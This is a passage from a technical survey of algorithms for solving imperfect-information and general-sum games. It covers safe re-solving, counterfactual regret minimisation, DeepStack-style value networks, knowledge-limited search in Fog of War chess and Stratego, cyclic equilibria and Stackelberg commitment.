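| Blueprint | 1/2, with 1/4 forfeited | 0.50 |
| Re-solving with the blueprint as prior | 3/4 | 0.50 |
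| Max-margin | 5/8 | 0.375 |
| Reach max-margin | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Best strategy | 1/4 | 0 |

The refined solution avoids the damage from unsafe solving but is no less exploitable than the blueprint. The blueprint's strategy for player 1 is misleading here, because a good player would sell heads coins more often. Experiments are needed to show how well such a prior works in larger games.

### Tests of the refinement

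Kubíček and colleagues tested three games: Leduc hold'em, five-card Goofspiel, and Liar's dice, in which players bid on the combined result of dice they roll in secret. For each game, they took 25 blueprints from different stages of a solver's run and generated 20 at random. They re-solved every sub-game at a chosen point with no prior, a uniform prior or the blueprint prior, then calculated the exploitability of the joined strategy.

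Adding a prior did not increase exploitability and often reduced it, sometimes by more than 50%. The re-solving gadget gained more from the prior than the max-margin gadget did. Max-margin solving was often better without a prior, as earlier researchers had found, but re-solving beat it in Leduc hold'em when a prior was added. The makers of DeepStack, a poker program from 2017, had also reported better early results with re-solving. The guessing game shows that max-margin solving can do worse even when every value is exact, so inaccurate value estimates, which researchers had often blamed for such results, are not the only possible cause.

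The solver needed more passes to converge when it used a prior. However, stopping it early gave results no worse than those without a prior, so the extra passes are not a reason to leave the prior out.

In larger versions of Goofspiel and Liar's dice, Kubíček and colleagues played the methods against each other, using estimated values instead of searching to the end of the game. They judged each method by its result against its toughest opponent. Unsafe solving did well in Goofspiel but poorly in Liar's dice, and max-margin solving did the reverse. Re-solving with the blueprint prior did well in both. These matches are weaker evidence than the exploitability tests because none of the opponents searched for a best reply.

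### When unsafe solving is worth using

Unsafe solving often improves a poor blueprint more than the safe methods do. In the flop hold'em tests with 200 groups, it reduced exploitability from 283.7 to 65.6, while max-margin solving reduced it only to 134.7. But with the best blueprint, unsafe solving raised exploitability from 41.4 to 396.8. Kubíček and colleagues also found that unsafe solving lost its advantage as the blueprint improved.

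Rock-paper-scissors shows how a nearly perfect blueprint can lead to a bad solution. Suppose both players' blueprints show paper with probability 0.34 and the other hands with probability 0.33 each. With unsafe solving, player 2 always shows scissors, which gains 0.01 a round against player 1's blueprint but raises player 2's exploitability from 0.01 to 1. A poor blueprint leaves more room for improvement, so a solution based on it can still be better than the blueprint.

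When reliable stopping values are available, the refined gadget leaves little reason to accept this risk. In exploitability tests by Kubíček and colleagues, re-solving with the blueprint prior did at least as well as unsafe solving and kept the safety guarantee. But unsafe solving is simpler because it needs no stopping values or added choices. This simplicity matters in games where a neural network has to estimate the stopping values.

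Kubicek and colleagues suggest that unsafe solving often won more against the blueprint in large games because their gadget scales each learning step by the probability that the opponent enters the sub-game, which may slow learning.

They also limit the damage from unsafe solving by penalising a strategy for moving away from a fixed reference strategy, here the blueprint. When a solver applies this penalty to a whole game, the exploitability of the exact solution is at most

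ε + M √(4ε / η)

- ε is the exploitability of the reference strategies.
- M is the size of the largest payoff.
- η is the strength of the penalty.

If M and η are both 1, the bound is 0.21 for a reference with an exploitability of 0.01, and about 0.02 for one with 0.0001. The protection is therefore strongest for good blueprints, where unsafe solving is otherwise most dangerous. In a rock-paper-scissors test, strategies stayed near equilibrium with a fixed reference but drifted away when the reference changed during training. The penalty also limits how far a solver can improve a weak blueprint. If a program solves only one sub-game this way, the bound applies only inside that sub-game, so exploitability in the whole game can exceed it.

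## Solving the whole game through its parts

Re-solving improves a strategy that already covers the whole game, but it doesn't provide that initial strategy. A solver can build one from separate parts by visiting them repeatedly. On each pass, it improves the strategy for each part against the current strategies for the others, so it doesn't have to solve one part before starting on the next.

### One learning problem per information set

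*Regret* is how much more a player would have earned over a series of games with the best fixed strategy than with the strategies they actually used. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, showed how to split regret among a player's information sets and reduce it at each one separately. In their method, *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), a program plays both sides of the game for many passes. At each information set I, it keeps a running total for every action a:

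R(I, a) = Σ (v(I, a) − v(I))

- v(I, a) is the counterfactual value of choosing a at I, with all other play unchanged.
- v(I) is the counterfactual value of I under the current strategy.
- The sign Σ means that one adds up the terms for all passes so far.

On the next pass, the program chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals, or with equal probability if no total is positive. This rule is called *regret matching*.

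A variant of rock-paper-scissors from *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) illustrates the rule. The winner gets 2 instead of 1 whenever either player shows scissors. In equilibrium, both players show rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. If both start by playing each hand a third of the time, their strategies match on every pass and each earns 0 on average, so the totals add up what each hand would have earned.

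| Pass | Probability of rock, paper, scissors | Totals after the pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, −1/3, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3, 2/3, −2 |
| 3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | −1/3, 1, −4/3 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | −4/3, 1, 2/3 |

The strategy on a single pass can be very poor, but the average over all passes approaches the equilibrium. After four passes, the average is rock 5/12, paper 1/2 and scissors 1/12. Always showing paper would have earned 1 in total, so the regret is 1/4 per pass. The average strategy's exploitability is also 1/4, because an opponent who always shows paper would win that much against it on average. In any two-player zero-sum game, if each player's regret is below ε per pass, neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching from their own average strategy while the other keeps theirs.

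Each player has only one information set in this game. For larger games, Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's regret in the whole game is at most the sum of the largest positive totals at their information sets. This holds because a player who changed their decisions at an information set I and everywhere after it would have gained at most the gain from changing the action at I alone, plus the gains available at their next information sets. Repeating this argument down the tree leaves only terms for individual information sets.

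With regret matching, the regret per pass is at most

Δ N √A / √T

where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, N is the number of the player's information sets, A is the largest number of actions at any of them, and T is the number of passes. Four times as many passes halve the bound.

CFR learns separately at each information set, but the parts of the game still depend on each other. The values at each information set depend on both players' current strategies elsewhere, so they change from pass to pass. The regret bound still holds because regret matching keeps local regret low whatever the other strategies are.

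Zinkevich and colleagues applied a card-sampling version of CFR to a simplified form of limit hold'em with 1.65 × 10¹² positions. Two billion passes took less than 14 days on four processors. Within the simplified game, the resulting strategy was exploitable for 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. The general bound is much too pessimistic here, because with 57 million information sets it is still more than a thousand times the payoff range after that many passes.

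### Solving a sub-game and discarding it

CFR has to store totals for every information set in the game. CFR-D, the algorithm that Burch and colleagues published together with safe re-solving, stores them only for the trunk. Each pass has four steps:

1. The program solves one public sub-game, given the current trunk strategy.
2. It adds the counterfactual values at the entry information sets to a running average.
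3. It discards the sub-game's strategy and moves on to the next sub-game.
4. When it has the values from every sub-game, it uses them to update the trunk by regret matching.

At the end, the program has an average trunk strategy and average entry values, but no sub-game strategies. It uses the re-solving gadget to rebuild the ones it needs during play.

The first step solves a sub-game with a fixed trunk, the method that gave "always rock" in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The method does no harm here because nobody plays this solution. Suppose player 1 chooses a hand in the trunk and player 2 replies in the sub-game, with the usual payoffs.

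| Pass | Player 1's probability of rock, paper, scissors | Solution for player 2 | Value of rock, paper, scissors to player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Always rock | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | Always scissors | 1, −1, 0 |
| 3 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | Always paper | −1, 0, 1 |
| Average | 1/3, 5/9, 1/9 | Discarded | 0, 0, 0 |

All three solutions for player 2 are fully exploitable, but the average entry values are correct. Re-solving the sub-game from these values gives player 2 the even mix. Player 1's average strategy still has an exploitability of 2/9 and needs more passes.

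Theorem 2 of Burch and colleagues states that after T passes, a player's total regret is at most

Δ|I_TR|√(AT) + T·N_S·ε_S

- |I_TR| is the number of information sets in the trunk.
- N_S is the number of information sets at which the sub-games begin.
- ε_S is the most that the player could still gain at any of these by changing strategy inside the sub-game.
- Δ and A have the same meaning as before.

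The proof follows the one for CFR, with the errors in the sub-games as extra terms at the bottom of the trunk. Dividing by T gives the regret per pass. In rock-paper-scissors, Δ is 2, A is 3 and player 1 has one information set in the trunk, so the first term is about 0.035 per pass after 10,000 passes. If player 1 could still gain 0.01 at each of the three entry information sets, the second term would add 0.03. More passes through the trunk would not reduce the second term.

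CFR-D extends the memory saving from the first section (√S instead of S) to games with hidden information. Burch and colleagues calculated that limit hold'em would need less than 16 gigabytes instead of more than 200 terabytes. However, CFR-D takes more computing time. Reaching an error of ε requires on the order of 1/ε² passes through the trunk, and each of those requires on the order of 1/ε² passes through every sub-game. The total is on the order of 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes about sixteen times as much work. Burch and colleagues considered this too slow for limit hold'em at the time.

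As with the stored values in re-solving, the solutions of the sub-games must be counterfactual best responses, not just any equilibrium. Suppose player 1 can stop and get 0, or enter a sub-game and then choose between 1 and −1. If the trunk strategy always stops, an ordinary equilibrium may include choosing −1. The sub-game then seems to be worth −1, so the trunk strategy keeps stopping. A counterfactual best response chooses 1, so the trunk strategy shifts to entering. CFR produces such solutions without any correction. With other solvers, one can correct the solution afterwards by choosing the best action at every unreached information set.

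Burch and colleagues tested CFR-D on Leduc hold'em with up to 32,000 passes through the trunk and up to 12,800 through each sub-game. More passes through the sub-games lowered exploitability until it levelled off, because errors from the trunk and from re-solving remained. With more passes through the trunk, exploitability levelled off at a lower value.

### Why a position has no single value

CFR-D still has to solve every sub-game to the end of the game on every pass. A chess program avoids searching to the end by looking a few moves ahead and estimating the value of each position it reaches. In games with hidden information, even exact position values are not enough to find an optimal strategy this way.

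In the rock-paper-scissors variant with doubled payoffs, each of player 1's hands is worth 0 in equilibrium. A program that looks one move ahead and uses these values will calculate that every strategy earns 0, even "always scissors". Brown and colleagues explain that the values hold only if player 2 keeps showing rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. If player 1 always showed scissors, player 2 would switch to rock and win 2 every time.

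The solution is to give a value to what both players know together with the probabilities of what they don't. Let r, p and s be the probabilities that player 1 shows rock, paper and scissors. If player 2 replies as well as possible, player 1 gets

V(r, p, s) = min(p − 2s, 2s − r, 2r − 2p)

The three terms are player 1's payoffs against rock, paper and scissors. With the even mix, V is −1/3. For V to be at least 0, p must be at least 2s, 2s at least r, and r at least p. All three conditions hold only if r = p = 2s, which gives 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. A program that looks one move ahead and maximises V therefore finds the equilibrium.

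A *public belief state* consists of the public situation and a probability distribution over each player's possible private information. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses a three-card poker game as an example. Suppose player 1 always bets with a king, bets a third of the time with a jack, and never bets with a queen. If player 1 checks, Bayes' rule gives a 40% chance of a jack and a 60% chance of a queen. If player 1 bet differently, the same check would lead to a different belief and usually a different value. A neural network that receives only the public moves therefore has no well-defined value to learn. Adding the player's card to the input does not help, because the opponent cannot see that card and so cannot respond to it.

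### Learning the values of beliefs

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) used counterfactual values in a program for two-player no-limit hold'em. The program never stores a strategy for the whole game. Before each of its moves, it solves the next few moves with CFR and uses a neural network to estimate the values beyond them. The network receives the size of the pot, the public cards and both players' *ranges*, which are the probabilities of their possible hands. It returns a counterfactual value for each hand of each player. Since the ranges change on every pass of CFR, the program has to run the network again each time.

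Between moves, DeepStack stores only its own range and a list of the opponent's counterfactual values. After its own move, it updates both from the strategy it just computed. After an opponent's bet, it changes neither, because the list already limits what the opponent can gain with each hand, whatever the opponent does. So it doesn't have to treat an unexpected bet as one of a few standard sizes.

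Theorem 1 of Moravčík and colleagues states that the exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T

- ε is an upper limit on the error of the estimated values.
- T is the number of CFR passes for each move.
- k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game.

The program can come as close to an equilibrium as one likes, without a blueprint, if its estimates are accurate enough and it makes enough passes. But the theorem assumes that the error is always below ε. Moravčík and colleagues trained the networks on about 11 million randomly generated poker situations, and a small average error on such examples does not rule out large errors in other situations.

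DeepStack also gave up the guarantee to gain speed. When it looks ahead, it considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes, and betting everything. This cuts each problem to about 10⁷ decision points, which one graphics card can solve in under five seconds, but the theorem no longer applies. It still beat professional players in a study of 44,000 hands. Brown and colleagues point out that these were not elite professionals, and that DeepStack never beat the best earlier programs.

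Two later systems made DeepStack's approach more general. DeepStack relied on poker knowledge to design its network's inputs and choose training examples. One of the later systems, ReBeL, from *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), instead learns the value of public belief states by playing against itself. Its guarantee has the same form as DeepStack's, with one error term from the value network and another from stopping CFR early.

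*Student of Games* (2021) presents one algorithm for games with and without hidden information. The algorithm gradually extends a search tree, using CFR to solve the part built so far and a value network to estimate values at the tree's edge. The paper proves that this procedure can approximately solve a game even if the estimates contain some error. As in DeepStack, the guarantee requires good value estimates for whatever beliefs arise during the search.

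### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

A program can also look only a few moves ahead without learning values for beliefs. Brown and colleagues let the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game at the point where the search stops. Each position there has a different value under each strategy, so they call the method *multi-valued states*. The opponent must choose the same strategy at all positions in an information set.

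In the doubled rock-paper-scissors game, player 2 could choose among "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" after player 1's move. Player 1 then has to prepare for all three, which again leads to 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. Leaving out a strategy can lead to losses. If player 1 assumed that player 2 could choose only rock or paper, it would show paper 80% of the time and scissors 20%, and expect to win 0.4. It would lose 1.6 on average to an opponent who always shows scissors.

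Proposition 1 of Brown and colleagues gives conditions under which a program can calculate an exact equilibrium strategy for the moves in the search. Player 1 must have followed an equilibrium strategy up to the search. The program must have the value that player 2 can get against this strategy at each entry information set. It must also have the value of every final position of the search for each pure strategy player 2 could use afterwards, with player 1 following the equilibrium.

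In practice, the program has neither the equilibrium nor all these values, so Brown and colleagues estimate them from a rough blueprint, which the program never plays directly. They obtain other strategies by changing the blueprint, for example by making the opponent ten times as likely to fold, or by repeatedly adding a good reply to the current solution. They used four strategies on the second betting round and ten on the first. Even a few strategies allow many combinations, because the opponent chooses separately at each information set. With ten strategies and 100 information sets, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

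With these approximations, the method no longer guarantees an equilibrium, but the poker program built this way beat two of the best earlier programs running on four processor cores with 16 gigabytes of memory. Pluribus, which beat elite players at poker with more than two players, also looked ahead without a value function for beliefs.

Equilibrium values beyond the search are also a problem when the aim is to exploit a weak opponent, because they assume that the opponent will make no mistakes there. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) presents the first depth-limited method that can exploit these later mistakes while remaining robust against a rational opponent.

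### Searching only what a player knows

Methods based on public beliefs become impractical when players have too much private information. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, but Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). To avoid this problem, Zhang and Sandholm (2021, *Subgame solving without common knowledge*) proposed searching only the positions that the player to move still considers possible.

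Suppose chance picks a whole number from 1 to 100, and the players then play a form of matching pennies whose payoffs depend on it. Player 1 learns only which pair the number is in, from pairs such as 2–3 and 4–5, while player 2 learns the same for pairs such as 1–2 and 3–4. If the number is 2, player 1 knows that it is 2 or 3, and so that player 2 has the pair 1–2 or 3–4. But if player 2 had 3–4, player 2 would have to consider that player 1 might have 4–5, and so on. The public sub-game therefore contains all 100 numbers, even though each player has narrowed the number down to at most two.

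The 2021 method, *knowledge-limited subgame solving*, keeps player 1's strategy fixed at every pair except 2–3. Player 2's replies still matter at 1–2 and 3–4, but the payoffs from the numbers 1 and 4 depend only on player 2's choices. The program can calculate these payoffs in advance and search only what follows 2 and 3.

This saving sacrifices safety. Zhang and Sandholm show this with a game in which player 1 learns the number exactly and player 2 learns nothing about it. The number doesn't affect the payoffs, and player 2 wins if the coins match. Suppose player 1's blueprint shows heads 52% of the time at every number, when 50% would be best. When the program solves for one number, it assumes that player 1 will still show heads 52% of the time at the other 99. Always showing tails at this number brings the overall share of heads down to 51.48%, which is closer to 50%. But the program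 makes the same correction at every number, so player 1 always shows tails and player 2 can win every game.

Zhang and Sandholm prove three ways to regain a guarantee:

- **Update the blueprint.** The program adds each new solution to the blueprint but uses it only in later games. Exploitability then never rises. In the example, after player 1 switches to tails at three numbers, the overall share of heads is 50.44%. At the fourth number, it is enough to reduce heads to 8%, which brings the share to exactly 50%.
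- **Search in fewer places.** The program searches only at information sets that are not linked through one of the opponent's information sets. In the example, this means searching at just one of the 100 numbers.
- **Accept a weaker guarantee.** If the blueprint is an exact equilibrium strategy, searching everywhere produces an *affine equilibrium*, a combination of equilibrium strategies whose weights add up to 1 but may be negative. An opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy cannot exploit it. To do so, the opponent would have to play a strategy that is itself exploitable.

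They also tested the method without any of these protections. They deliberately weakened the blueprints by requiring a quarter of the probability at each decision to be spread evenly over all actions. Payoffs ranged from −1 to 1.

| Game | Exploitability of the blueprint | Exploitability after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Four-card Goofspiel, prizes in random order | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Liar's dice, five-sided die | 0.181 | 0.125 |
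| Leduc hold'em | 0.0207 | 0.0191 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.0124 | 0.0015 |
| Matching pennies with 100 numbers | 0.0013 | 0.0098 |

The search reduced exploitability in every game except matching pennies with 100 numbers, where it increased exploitability more than sevenfold. These results suggest the danger is uncommon in ordinary games, but all the test games were small enough to solve exactly.

### Fog of War chess

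The public sub-games of Fog of War chess are far too large to search. A player may have to consider a million positions, and Zhang and Sandholm calculate that the public sub-game can start from 10¹⁸ positions. Their 2021 program used knowledge-limited search and lost 9–1 to the highest-rated human player. Its successor, Obscuro, beat the top-ranked player 16–4 and scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the older program, while running on consumer hardware.

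Obscuro keeps a list of all positions consistent with its observations and samples at most a few hundred of them for each search. Unlike the 2021 program, it also recomputes its strategy for other positions that the opponent may think possible. In the number game, this would mean optimising player 1's strategy at 1 and 4 as well as at 2 and 3. Obscuro scored 58.0% against a version without this change.

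Zhang and Sandholm prove that Obscuro's way of extending the search tree leads to an equilibrium of any finite two-player zero-sum game, given unlimited time. But Obscuro also leaves out positions that the player can rule out, even though they belong to the public sub-game, and the proof doesn't cover this. Like the 2021 method, Obscuro therefore has no safety guarantee. It also has no blueprint for the whole game, only the results of its previous search, so it is unclear what its exploitability should be compared with.

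Obscuro also uses the kind of value that fails in rock-paper-scissors, because it evaluates positions at the edge of its search with Stockfish, a chess engine that assumes both players can see the board. In 2021, Zhang and Sandholm argued that this causes less trouble in Fog of War chess because a position's value depends mainly on how many pieces each side has, which both players know. They also expected a deeper search to reduce the error. When they replaced Stockfish's evaluation in Obscuro with a simple count of pieces and visible squares, the program still scored 55.0% against its 2021 predecessor, so better search accounts for part of the improvement.

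### Search with neural networks

Ataraxos, the Stratego program from the first section, doesn't calculate public beliefs. One network learns by self-play to choose moves and predict results, and another learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. During a game, the program samples possible arrangements of those pieces and plays out candidate moves with the first network. It then updates its strategy for the current decision with one more step of the kind used in training.

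Ataraxos takes only one step, so, as Kubicek and colleagues note, the size of that step limits how much the search can increase exploitability. This is a weaker guarantee than that of safe re-solving. The step size also limits how much the search can improve play. Besides beating Niemeijer, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. Sokota and colleagues trained it for a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier industrial projects had spent millions without reaching the level of the best players.

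They used the same design for Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces per player, and won all four 50-game series against three leading players. The design also set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the best earlier programs at *dou dizhu*, a card game in which two players team up against a third.

Self-play can also work well without splitting the game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained one network to play Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. Training took seven days on four graphics cards, with only wins and losses as feedback. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. As with Ataraxos, these results don't bound its exploitability.

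Kubicek and colleagues tried to give neural-network search a stronger guarantee. Their program continues training during a game, starting from the current situation, and can take many steps instead of one. A third network generates possible sequences of earlier moves, so the program doesn't have to list every position. The re-solving gadget's guarantee is only approximate here, because training stops early and the networks estimate the values. The penalty for moving away from a fixed reference strategy also helps by limiting how far the strategy can change in a knowledge-limited search.

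Kubicek and colleagues compared these methods with the one-step search from Ataraxos in large versions of Battleship and Goofspiel. Each program had 10 or 30 seconds per decision, and its opponent spent the same time on further training from the start of the game. All the new methods did better than the one-step search, and the win rate in Battleship exceeded 80%. With more time, the methods that searched the public sub-game improved, but the knowledge-limited search seemed to get worse. The program had to restore its original network after every game, because changes made for one sub-game had harmed its play in others.

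## Several equilibria and the value of commitment

The guarantees for hidden information in the last few sections apply to two-player zero-sum games. In those games, all equilibria of a proper subgame have the same value, so the value passed up the tree doesn't depend on which equilibrium a solver finds. A player also gains nothing by announcing a strategy in advance. General-sum games have neither property, and solving their subgames separately can fail to produce an optimal strategy even when the players see every past move.

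### Choosing among the equilibria of a sub-game

In the *battle of the sexes* game, two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Both choose between A and B at the same time. If both choose A, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose B, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 3. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

Suppose player 1 first chooses between entering and taking an outside option, which ends the game and gives each player a payoff of 2. Player 2 sees whether player 1 has entered, so the part after entry is a proper subgame. This subgame has three equilibria.

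| Equilibrium after entry | Payoffs after entry | Player 1's first move | Payoffs in the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 3, 1 | Enter | 3, 1 |
| Both choose B | 1, 3 | Stay out | 2, 2 |
| Each chooses their own favourite with probability 3/4 | 3/4, 3/4 | Stay out | 2, 2 |

By Kuhn's decomposition theorem, each row gives an equilibrium of the whole game, and all three are subgame perfect. Backward induction therefore doesn't determine whether player 1 should enter. If a solver returns only one equilibrium of the sub-game, the answer depends on which one it happens to find.

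In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a general theory of how to choose among equilibria. One of its principles is *subgame consistency*, which requires the theory to choose the same equilibrium for a sub-game whether it stands alone or belongs to a larger game. In this example, the two players' positions after entry are symmetric. A rule that depends only on the sub-game and treats both players alike must choose the mixed equilibrium, since each of the other two favours one player, and Player 1 then stays out.

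Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens had argued in 1986 that one should not solve such a sub-game as if it stood alone, because the decision to enter carries information. Their argument, an example of *forward induction*, has three steps:

1. Entering and then choosing B earns player 1 at most 1, which is less than the 2 from staying out. A sensible player 1 never does this.
2. If player 1 enters, player 2 can therefore conclude that player 1 will choose A. Player 2's best reply is A.
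3. Player 1 can predict this reply, so player 1 enters and gets 3.

This argument depends on the value of the outside option. If that option were worth only 0.5 to player 1, entering and choosing B could be sensible, and entry would not reveal player 1's plan. As in Coin Toss, an option that player 1 turned down affects how player 2 should play. But in Coin Toss player 2 could not see the coin, whereas here the only thing player 2 doesn't know is what player 1 is about to do.

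Defenders of subgame consistency can reply that the outside option no longer matters once player 1 has turned it down, because the remaining moves and payoffs are the same as if it had never existed. If both players expected B after entry, player 1 should have stayed out, so player 2 may regard entry as a slip that gives no information about player 1's next move. Selten's perfect equilibrium treats unexpected moves in this way.

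The case for forward induction is that entry makes sense if player 1 expects both players to choose A, which gives player 2 a better explanation than a mistake. However, this explanation requires player 1 to have doubted that player 2 would choose B. If player 2 had a firm reputation for choosing B, a mistake would be the more natural explanation.

Forward induction can also lead to surprisingly strong conclusions. In 1992, Elchanan Ben-Porath and Eddie Dekel studied games in which a player can publicly destroy some of their own money before play. Suppose player 1 has no outside option but can burn 1. Burning it and then choosing B earns at most 0, while player 1 can secure 3/4 without burning anything by choosing A a quarter of the time. Burning the money would therefore signal that player 1 will choose A, and would earn 3 − 1 = 2. Not burning it and choosing B earns at most 1, which is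 less than 2, so not burning signals A as well. Player 1 therefore gets 3 without destroying anything, just because burning the money was possible. Some game theorists accept this conclusion, while others see it as a reason to distrust the method.

A solver that uses subgame consistency can solve each sub-game once and store one equilibrium. If it uses forward induction instead, the choice of equilibrium also depends on what the players gave up to reach the sub-game. The solver could postpone that choice by storing every equilibrium, but ten separate sub-games with three equilibria each already give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

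### When values do not determine the strategy

In a game with loops, knowing the right values may not be enough to find the strategy. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005) proved this for stochastic games, which they call Markov games, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*. Their example has two situations, with player 1 moving in the first and player 2 in the second. The player who moves can either keep play in the current situation or send it to the other. Both players see everything, and the discount factor is 3/4.

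| Situation and player to move | Move | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 | Next situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, player 1 | Keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, player 1 | Send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2, player 2 | Keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, player 2 | Send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If player 1 always sends, player 2 does best to send too, but then player 1 does better to keep. Player 2 then does better to keep as well, after which player 1 wants to send again. So no pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium, although the players take turns and hide nothing. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

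In this equilibrium, keeping and sending are each worth 4 in total to the player who moves, so player 2 does not gain by sending with probability 5/12 rather than any other probability. In situation 2, the rest of the game is worth 7 to player 1 if player 2 keeps and 3 if player 2 sends. Player 1 is indifferent in situation 1 only if these average 16/3, which requires player 2 to send with probability 5/12.

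Adding 1/4 to player 1's payoff for sending and to player 1's payoff when player 2 keeps changes the equilibrium. Player 2 now sends with probability 1/2, which lowers the average value of situation 2 to player 1 from 16/3 to 5. The higher payoffs exactly offset this drop, so every move in both situations has the same value to each player as before. A program that stores only the values of moves therefore cannot distinguish the two games, even though their equilibria differ. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that for every game of this kind there is another with the same move values but a different equilibrium.

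The values of the situations do differ between the twins. Zinkevich and colleagues note that a program might succeed by storing these as well, but they knew of no algorithm that did so. The result is consistent with Zhu's theorem on stationary strategies, which requires continuation values to come from the chosen strategies. If both moves are worth 4, any lottery over them is an equilibrium of the augmented sub-game, but most lotteries would change the values.

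Repeating Shapley's steps doesn't find the equilibrium either. The table starts from a guess of 0 for every value and shows how much each move is worth to the player who makes it.

| Step | Player 1: keep, send | Player 1's choice | Player 2: keep, send | Player 2's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | Keep | 1, 0 | Keep |
| 2 | 1.75, 2.25 | Send | 1.75, 0 | Keep |
| 3 | 2.69, 3.94 | Send | 2.31, 2.81 | Send |
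| 4 | 3.95, 1.27 | Keep | 3.11, 3.23 | Send |
| 5 | 3.96, 2.21 | Keep | 3.43, 2.43 | Keep |

The choices have gone through all four combinations and returned to the first. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that in this game the values never converge to those of the stationary equilibrium, whichever rule the program uses to choose among equilibria at each step.

They suggest using the cycle itself. In a *cyclic equilibrium*, the players rotate through a fixed list of strategies according to a shared clock, and no player can gain by departing from it. The list is the program's choices in reverse order, because each step of the calculation looks one move further back from the end. For games like this one, they prove that the program always finds such a cycle after finitely many steps, given a standard rule for breaking ties.

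Their tests suggest that cycles are common. They generated 1,000 random turn-taking games for each combination of two to five situations and two to ten moves. Repeated steps sometimes failed to find a stationary equilibrium, and nearly half of these failures were in games that had no stationary equilibrium without lotteries. But the steps settled into a cycle of at most 100 strategies in 99.99% of games. They also tested games with simultaneous moves, ten situations and three moves per player. None of the methods found a stationary equilibrium in 26% of these games, but one method found a cyclic equilibrium in about 99% of them.

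### The value of a binding promise

Suppose an entrant is deciding whether to compete with an incumbent. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent earns 2 and the entrant earns 0. If the entrant enters, the incumbent can share the market, which gives each of them 1, or fight, which gives each of them −1. Backward induction starts after entry, where the incumbent prefers 1 to −1 and shares. The entrant therefore enters, and the incumbent earns 1.

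An incumbent who could sign a binding contract to fight would do better. The entrant would stay out because the contract, unlike the chain store's empty threat, would force the incumbent to fight if the entrant came in. The incumbent would then earn 2 without fighting.

Solving the stages separately misses this plan because fighting is never the incumbent's best move at the stage where it would happen. Planning to fight helps the incumbent only by influencing the entrant's earlier decision, so the incumbent has no reason to follow through once that decision is made. Economists call such a plan *time-inconsistent*. Backward induction starts from the last stage, so it discards the threat before it reaches the decision that the threat would influence.

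Game theorists model commitment with a leader and a follower. In a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader commits to a strategy, which may include lotteries, and the follower plays a best reply. If several replies are equally good for the follower, the follower picks the one the leader prefers. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) calls the leader's payoff under this rule the *highest leader payoff*, to distinguish it from the lower payoff that other ways of breaking ties can give.

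Committing to a lottery over moves can help the leader even if all moves are visible. The incumbent needs to fight only half the time, because the entrant's expected payoff from entering is then (1 − 1) / 2 = 0. In an example from *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (2022), the leader gets 2 from the best commitment without lotteries, but 2.8 by committing to go left with probability 3/5 and right with probability 2/5.

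Some games are immune to commitments. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) adds a commitment move before a game and tests whether the set of equilibria stays the same. The entry game fails this test. The test can be done efficiently for games with visible moves and two commitments, but it is NP-hard with more than two players, even if only one can commit, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases.

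### Passing a frontier up the tree

One can still solve a game with commitments by working backwards if each sub-game passes more than one pair of payoffs back to the game that contains it. *Function Approximation for Solving Stackelberg Equilibrium in Large Perfect Information Games* (Ling, Kolter and Fang, 2022) gives an example in which the follower can stay or leave. Leaving gives both players 0. If the follower stays, the leader can be selfish, which gives the leader 10 and the follower −1, or generous, which gives the leader −1 and the follower 1.

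Without commitment, the leader would act selfishly if the follower stayed, so the follower leaves and the leader gets 0. If the leader commits to choosing each of the two options with equal probability, the follower expects (−1 + 1) / 2 = 0 from staying, and stays. The leader then expects (10 − 1) / 2 = 4.5.

The value of the sub-game to the leader depends on what the follower could get by leaving. If the follower can get k by leaving, the leader has to promise the follower k on average, and can then get at most (9 − 11k) / 2 from the sub-game.

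| Follower's payoff from leaving | Probability of being generous | Leader's payoff if the follower stays |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/4 | 7.25 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 3/4 | 1.75 |

Solving the sub-game therefore has to produce the whole relation between the two players' payoffs for use in the larger game. Ling and colleagues call this relation the *enforceable payoff frontier*. It gives the most the leader can get for each payoff to the follower. They show that no shorter summary would be enough, because one could reconstruct the frontier from the answers for different values of k.

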